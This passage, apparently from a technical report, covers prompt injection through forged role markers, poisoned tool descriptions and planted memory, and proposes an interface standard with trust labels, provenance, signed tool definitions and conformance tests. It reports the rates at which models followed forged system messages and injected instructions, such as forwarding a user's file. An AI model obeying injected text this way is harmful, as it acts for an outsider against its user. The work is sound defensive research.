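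Undoing it takes more than leaving the old format out of new data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, showed this with the opening words of a reply. Starting a reply with "Okay" makes Olmo 3 7B reason at length, and "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in its mid-training data. They repeated a shorter mid-training run with edited versions of the data and tested the results on mathematics problems:

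1. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Accuracy on replies that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, so the model had learned a new cue.
2. Replies that began with "Okay" still scored 38.3%, even though the word was gone from the mid-training data. The model had learned this association earlier.
3. They then put "Okay" in place of the "Question:" label in short question-and-answer documents. After this, a reply that began with "Okay" went on to pose a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

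The experiment concerned reasoning cues, so it applies to roles only by analogy. But it suggests that if a developer introduced new role markers and simply stopped using the old ones, the old ones would still work and an attacker could use them. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, plain labels such as "System:" still worked on Llama 3.1 8B, although that model's real markers are reserved tokens. To stop an old label from working, developers would probably need training examples in which it appears inside a document and has no authority.

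### Application code

Many applications lose the boundary between trusted and untrusted text before they send a prompt to the model. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) studied prompts in open-source projects, where developers often write them as fixed text with placeholders. A mail application might have a sentence asking for a summary, followed by a placeholder for the email. The code inserts the email and can then send the request and the email as one user message.

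At that point, no adapter, template or tokenizer can recover where the email starts. The placeholder in the application marked the exact spot, so the developer could send the two parts separately. This is a small change to one program, but the developers of every program that works this way would have to make it, because the provider can't make it for them.

Developers also have little reason to go first. Separating the email does not help until the API accepts a label for it and the model has learned to use that label, while a provider gains little from adding a label that few applications would use. Application code is therefore probably the hardest layer to change, even though each repair is easy.

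### New formats with old weaknesses

A format can be easy to replace, but the weak separation between roles can remain. Harmony was a new design, yet attacks using forged Harmony messages succeeded against gpt-oss-120b about half the time in Chang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b followed nearly every plain injection, even with a warning.

Developers who want better separation can also train for it within an existing format, without waiting for the industry to agree on new markers. Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini much more resistant to injections through training alone, keeping the same conversation roles.

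Part of the weakness is in the model, not the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues wrote misspelled copies of role markers that could not produce a reserved id under any tokenizer setting they tested. When the system message only described the task, attacks using these copies succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with about 62% for the same instruction without them. The model is responding to text that merely looks like a boundary, so no change to the tokenizer can remove that difference.

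The tokenizer gave no further protection to published models that other researchers had already trained to separate instructions from data. That training had lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 points. Without such training, the tokenizer reduced the success rate of forged system messages from 98.0% to 66.6% without lowering accuracy. Operators could adopt that partial protection now. Most of the remaining weakness is in the weights. Whichever format the model reads, a developer has to reduce that weakness through training, which may make the model less useful.

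## What a safer interface standard would have to specify

A standard for model interfaces can determine what information the model and the harness receive about each piece of text, though it can't change the model's weights. In the email example, the application had the information that the email came from outside, but the message list had no field for it.

Faibish (2026), in *The Case for an IETF Working Group on Large Language Model Security*, asks the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, to address the problem. The draft calls for "a documented trust model distinguishing instruction content from data content" and would treat every action a model triggers as crossing a privilege boundary, but it doesn't define a protocol. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines one part of what a standard would need, a content type for untrusted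 text, and the other requirements have to be worked out from known failures.

| Requirement | Failure behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Message text never becomes a reserved token, including tool-protocol tokens | All 256 tokenizers in one audit turned typed markers into real ones by default | Yang and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues |
| Source and authority are separate fields | One role label covers both a user's request and a stranger's pasted text | Inference |
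| Untrusted text has its own content type | A developer had to type the label into the prompt | OpenAI |
| Provenance survives summaries, memory and delegation to other agents | One agent passed an injection to another as trusted text | Peters-Gill and colleagues for delegation; inference for summaries and memory |
| Tool definitions and templates have a named author and a fixed version | Servers can change a description after approval, and strangers can replace a template | Invariant Labs for pinned descriptions; inference for the rest |
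| Code outside the model enforces permissions | All 13 frontier models in one contest sometimes obeyed injections | Open Responses; Model Context Protocol; Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Software returns an error if it can't carry a trust label | Gemma 3's template silently merges system and user text | Inference |

"Inference" means that the requirement follows from the failure beside it, but none of the works cited here proposes it in that form.

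### Encoding every field

The encoding rule has to cover more than message bodies, because templates also insert tool names, descriptions and comments from schemas. Harmony puts a tool's name in the header, where a role would otherwise go. Model Context Protocol recommends that tool names contain only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. This excludes the angle brackets and vertical bars found in many role markers, but still allows a tool to be named "developer", which could be confused with the role. A renderer can avoid this by adding a prefix, as OpenAI does when it addresses a function as "functions.foo".

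### Source and authority

OpenAI defines a message's role as its source, then uses the role to set the authority of any instructions in it. But text with the same role can deserve different levels of trust or authority. A calculator's output and a stranger's web page both arrive as tool results, and the agent shouldn't follow instructions in either, but it has much better reason to believe the calculator's output. When a user pastes an article alongside a request, both arrive in the same message, but only the request should have the user's authority.

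A safer format would therefore attach a source and an authority level to each piece of content within a message. Content of the untrusted-text type would always have the authority level "none". A developer could use this type to mark an email correctly without learning the rest of the scheme.

The server also has to check who sets these fields. If a caller's credentials allow authority up to level c, the server should accept a label a only if a ≤ c. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (Chen et al., 2026) gives a similar rule that a router should strip user-identifying headers from client requests and trust only those added by the authentication layer. Checking labels against credentials prevents a caller from claiming the provider's authority, but an application can still mislabel a stranger's text as its own.

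Adapters also have to preserve trust labels. Open Responses lets providers add their own fields but recommends making them optional, so that other clients can safely ignore them. That works for a field about response times, but ignoring a trust label turns the email back into ordinary text. A server that doesn't support the label should reject the request. Open Responses already has a similar rule for conversations that are too long. If the developer has turned truncation off, the server must return an error instead of silently dropping content.

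### Summaries, memory and other agents

CaMeL gives a computed value all the sources of its inputs. A standard could add a rule for authority, so that text z made from texts x and y gets the lower of their two levels:

authority(z) = min(authority(x), authority(y))

This would matter in Open Responses, which has an endpoint that compacts a long conversation into the starting point for the client's next request. Every item must have an id, a type and a status, but no field records whose words went into it. After compaction, the outsider's sentence about forwarding a file could reappear as an unfinished task.

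However, applying the minimum rule to a whole conversation would leave the summary with no authority, and the agent would lose its task. Compaction should therefore copy the developer's and user's instructions word for word into separate items and summarise only the rest, although this uses more tokens. Memory needs the same treatment. Otherwise, an email could plant a "preference" that the agent later attributes to the user.

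OpenAI describes a record called ScopeOfAutonomy for delegating work to other agents. It must include a time after which the agent stops, and it could also list the allowed tools, any constraints on them and the maximum cost. Sub-agents must work under the same scope. If the harness passes this record along with the request, it can reject calls outside that scope, whichever agent makes them.

### Definitions and templates with an author

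Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have no field for an author or a version. The specification warns that two servers may each offer a tool called "search" and that even a server's name may not be unique. A server should notify subscribed clients when its tool list changes, but the notice doesn't include what changed, and a malicious server could choose not to send the notice.

A safer tool definition would include its publisher, its version and a signature over the full text, so that the harness could pin it as it would a chat template and ask for approval again after any change. A signature doesn't show that a definition is harmless, so each definition should also have authority only over calls to its own tool. For example, the definition of a tool that adds numbers would have no authority over where email is sent.

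### The email example again

Under such an interface, the conversation would look like this once the agent has written its summary:

| Part | Source | Authority | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Provider | System | Version of the template that renders it |
| Standing instructions | Developer | Developer | None |
| Definition of the mail reader | Mail company | Developer, for this tool only | Publisher, version, signature |
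| Request for a summary | User | User | Scope: mail reader only, ten minutes |
| Tool call | Model | None | Id of the user's request |
| Sender and date | Mail server | None | Id of the tool call |
| Text of the email | Outsider | None | Untrusted-text type, id of the tool call |
| Summary | Model | None | Derived from the email |

The template would put a reserved marker for untrusted text before the email and encode the email's contents separately. A model developer could also mark every token, for instance with ASIDE's rotation. The standard could allow either method, as long as no text can produce the mark.

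| Field or rule | What it prevents | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | The email can't end the tool result with a genuine marker | Ignoring imitations written in ordinary tokens |
| Source | The record doesn't present the outsider's words as the mail company's | Judging whether the email is true |
| Authority | The harness doesn't count the email as the user's consent | Not obeying it |
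| Untrusted-text type | The email doesn't gain authority if an application puts it in a user message | Noticing pasted text that nobody marked |
| Derived-from field | The summary doesn't become the user's words in a later turn | Keeping the injected instruction out of the summary |
| Publisher and version | A server can't change an approved description unnoticed | Resisting a description that was harmful from the start |
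| Scope | The harness refuses to forward the file | Writing a complete and honest summary |

The scope is simple here because the user asked only for a summary. If the user had asked the agent to forward the file to Anna, the scope would include the forwarding tool with Anna as the only recipient. If the address had to come from the email, the harness would need to ask the user to confirm it.

### How far the comparison with SQL holds

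Parameterised queries are a reliable defence against SQL injection. The application sends the database a query with placeholders, and sends the values separately. A value that contains SQL commands remains a string, because the database has already fixed the structure of the query.

Separate encoding does the same for message boundaries. The template fixes where each message begins and ends, and nothing in the email can add another boundary. CaMeL comes closer still, since its privileged model writes the program before any model reads the email. The comparison also applies to memory. A stored summary can mislead an agent weeks later, just as a value that an application stored safely can cause an injection if another program later pastes it into a query.

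Inside the model, the comparison fails. A database handles a value by fixed rules, whatever the value says. A language model computes

p(next token | instructions, email)

and the email has to influence this probability, or the model couldn't summarise it. At no step do the email's words become inert.

SQL has a grammar that defines what a command is, but in ordinary language a question in an email can be data or an implied instruction to answer, depending on what the user asked for. Also, nobody wants a database to run commands it finds in a customer's name, whereas programmers do want a coding agent to follow the instructions in a README.

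### Conformance tests

Some requirements concern ordinary software, which can pass or fail a test outright:

- *Fixed bytes.* The tester puts the text of every marker into every field that accepts text and reads back the token ids. Any reserved id is a failure. The ids must also decode to exactly the original text, because otherwise a filter that deletes markers would pass.
- *Round trips.* The tester sends a labelled email through an adapter, a compaction, a memory store and a second agent. Each must preserve the label, make it stricter or return an error.
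- *A scripted model.* The tester replaces the model with a script that requests every forbidden call. If the harness runs any of them, its permissions depend on the model's good behaviour.
- *Logs.* From the log alone, an auditor must be able to rebuild the exact input, including token ids, labels, the template's hash and the version of each tool definition. A text-only log can't show whether a marker was genuine. Such logs will contain private emails, so operators also have to restrict access to them.

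Tests of the model itself produce rates rather than a pass or fail. Testers can reuse the fixed-bytes comparison here by giving the model the same forged message with and without reserved ids, keeping the number of tokens equal as Zhan and colleagues did. The difference shows how much damage a tokenizer bug would do. Testers should run the comparison with reasoning on and off, since the difference can be much larger with reasoning off.

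In a role swap, the tester puts one sentence, such as "Forward the file to Anna", in two places and computes

D = P(call | sentence in the user's request) − P(call | same sentence in untrusted text)

A model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero. A model can score near 1 only by using the label, provided that the tester also varies the sentence's style and position so that neither reveals the role.

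Testing should end with adaptive attacks on the complete system. Testing only with fixed attacks can be very misleading, as the failures of spotlighting and prompt sandwiching showed. A useful report would give the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, the cost of each success, and the share of ordinary tasks completed under the same settings.

### What existing standards cover

None of the current standards meets the whole list. Open Responses has the strongest rule. It lets a developer limit a request to certain tools and requires the server to reject or suppress calls to any others. But the other tools' definitions stay in the model's input, which lets servers reuse cached text, so a poisoned description among them, like the one in Invariant Labs' second attack on Cursor, could still redirect the user's email.

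According to Model Context Protocol, every MCP request now carries the client's name and version, which identify the application but not the person or document that prompted the call. The group considering annotations on tool results can only make recommendations under MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* of April 2026. Developers could first try a provenance label in MCP's general metadata field, as the maintainers suggest for new annotations. The maintainers caution that off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognise.

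The IETF draft on inference APIs is mainly about routing requests among providers. Its first version, *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2025), treats OpenAI's Responses API as a de facto standard and adds optional headers. It also lets a router choose an agent's tools based on the context of the conversation, which could include the outsider's email. The 2026 version expired in September, and its security section covers credentials, privacy and access control but not prompt injection.

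Other IETF work is at an early stage. Forkast reports that participants at a July 2026 meeting voted 154 to 51 to create a working group on agent protocols, then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed the group as not yet chartered that month. *LLM-Stream* (Rosomakho and Pallagatti, 2026) would standardise the data that a model's server streams to an application, but does not cover tools or agents.

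The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been seeking input on AI agents. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* describes a January 2026 request for information. Smith (2026), in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*, covers a February paper that asks for feedback on how to apply identity standards to agents. Neither NIST document sets requirements for a message format.

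| Requirement | Open Responses | Model Context Protocol | Chen et al. | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe encoding | Left to each server | Servers must "sanitize" outputs, with no rule about markers | Not covered | None set |
| Separate source and authority | Role and item type only | Audience and priority, but no author | User's identity and roles, for a whole request | None set |
| Untrusted-text type | No | No | No | None set |
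| Lasting provenance | Links to earlier responses, without sources | Client's name and version | Links between conversations, without sources | None set |
| Author and version of definitions | No | No | No | None set |
| Enforced permissions | Required for the list of allowed tools | Scopes if the server uses authorisation; human approval only recommended | Access to models and providers by user role | Feedback sought on identity and authorisation |
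| Error instead of a lost label | No | No | No | None set |

### Objections

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, and a permanent "no authority" label would prevent this. The format therefore needs a delegation field that names the document, its version and the purpose. In OpenAI's example of the shop, the developer would give the user's saved preferences authority over style only. Naming the version would help if an attacker changed a web page after the user last checked it, because the harness could detect the change and ask the user again. It wouldn't help a user who never read the page. When the user delegates in an ordinary sentence, a model could fill in the field, as long as it reads only the user's request, so that the document can't influence how much authority it receives.

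Even if the model ignores a label, a harness can act on it in ordinary code, for example to apply stricter approval rules after a tool returns untrusted text. Training methods such as StruQ also depend on the application separating instructions from data first.

According to Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a hint that it can't trust. A harness can accept any server's warning that content is untrusted, because a false warning reduces convenience somewhat but not security. It should accept a claim of safety only from a server it has independent reason to trust.

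Strict separation can also make agents less useful, though the effect varies widely between measures. Nameless tokenization made models better at handling text that contains markers, and SecPO's training hardly changed how many tasks were completed. CaMeL's policy checks, however, nearly halved task completion on banking tasks. A standard could require safe encoding and correct labels everywhere and let operators choose how strict their policies are.

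A shared format would also give attackers the same target across many products. Keeping formats secret offers little protection, since Deng and colleagues broke closed models with variants of public templates. But the standard can be limited to the fields in the API, leaving each model developer to choose its own markers and train its own vectors, so an imitation tuned to one model might fail on another. A mistake in the shared rules could still affect every product that follows them, which is a good reason for the open review across vendors that Faibish wants.
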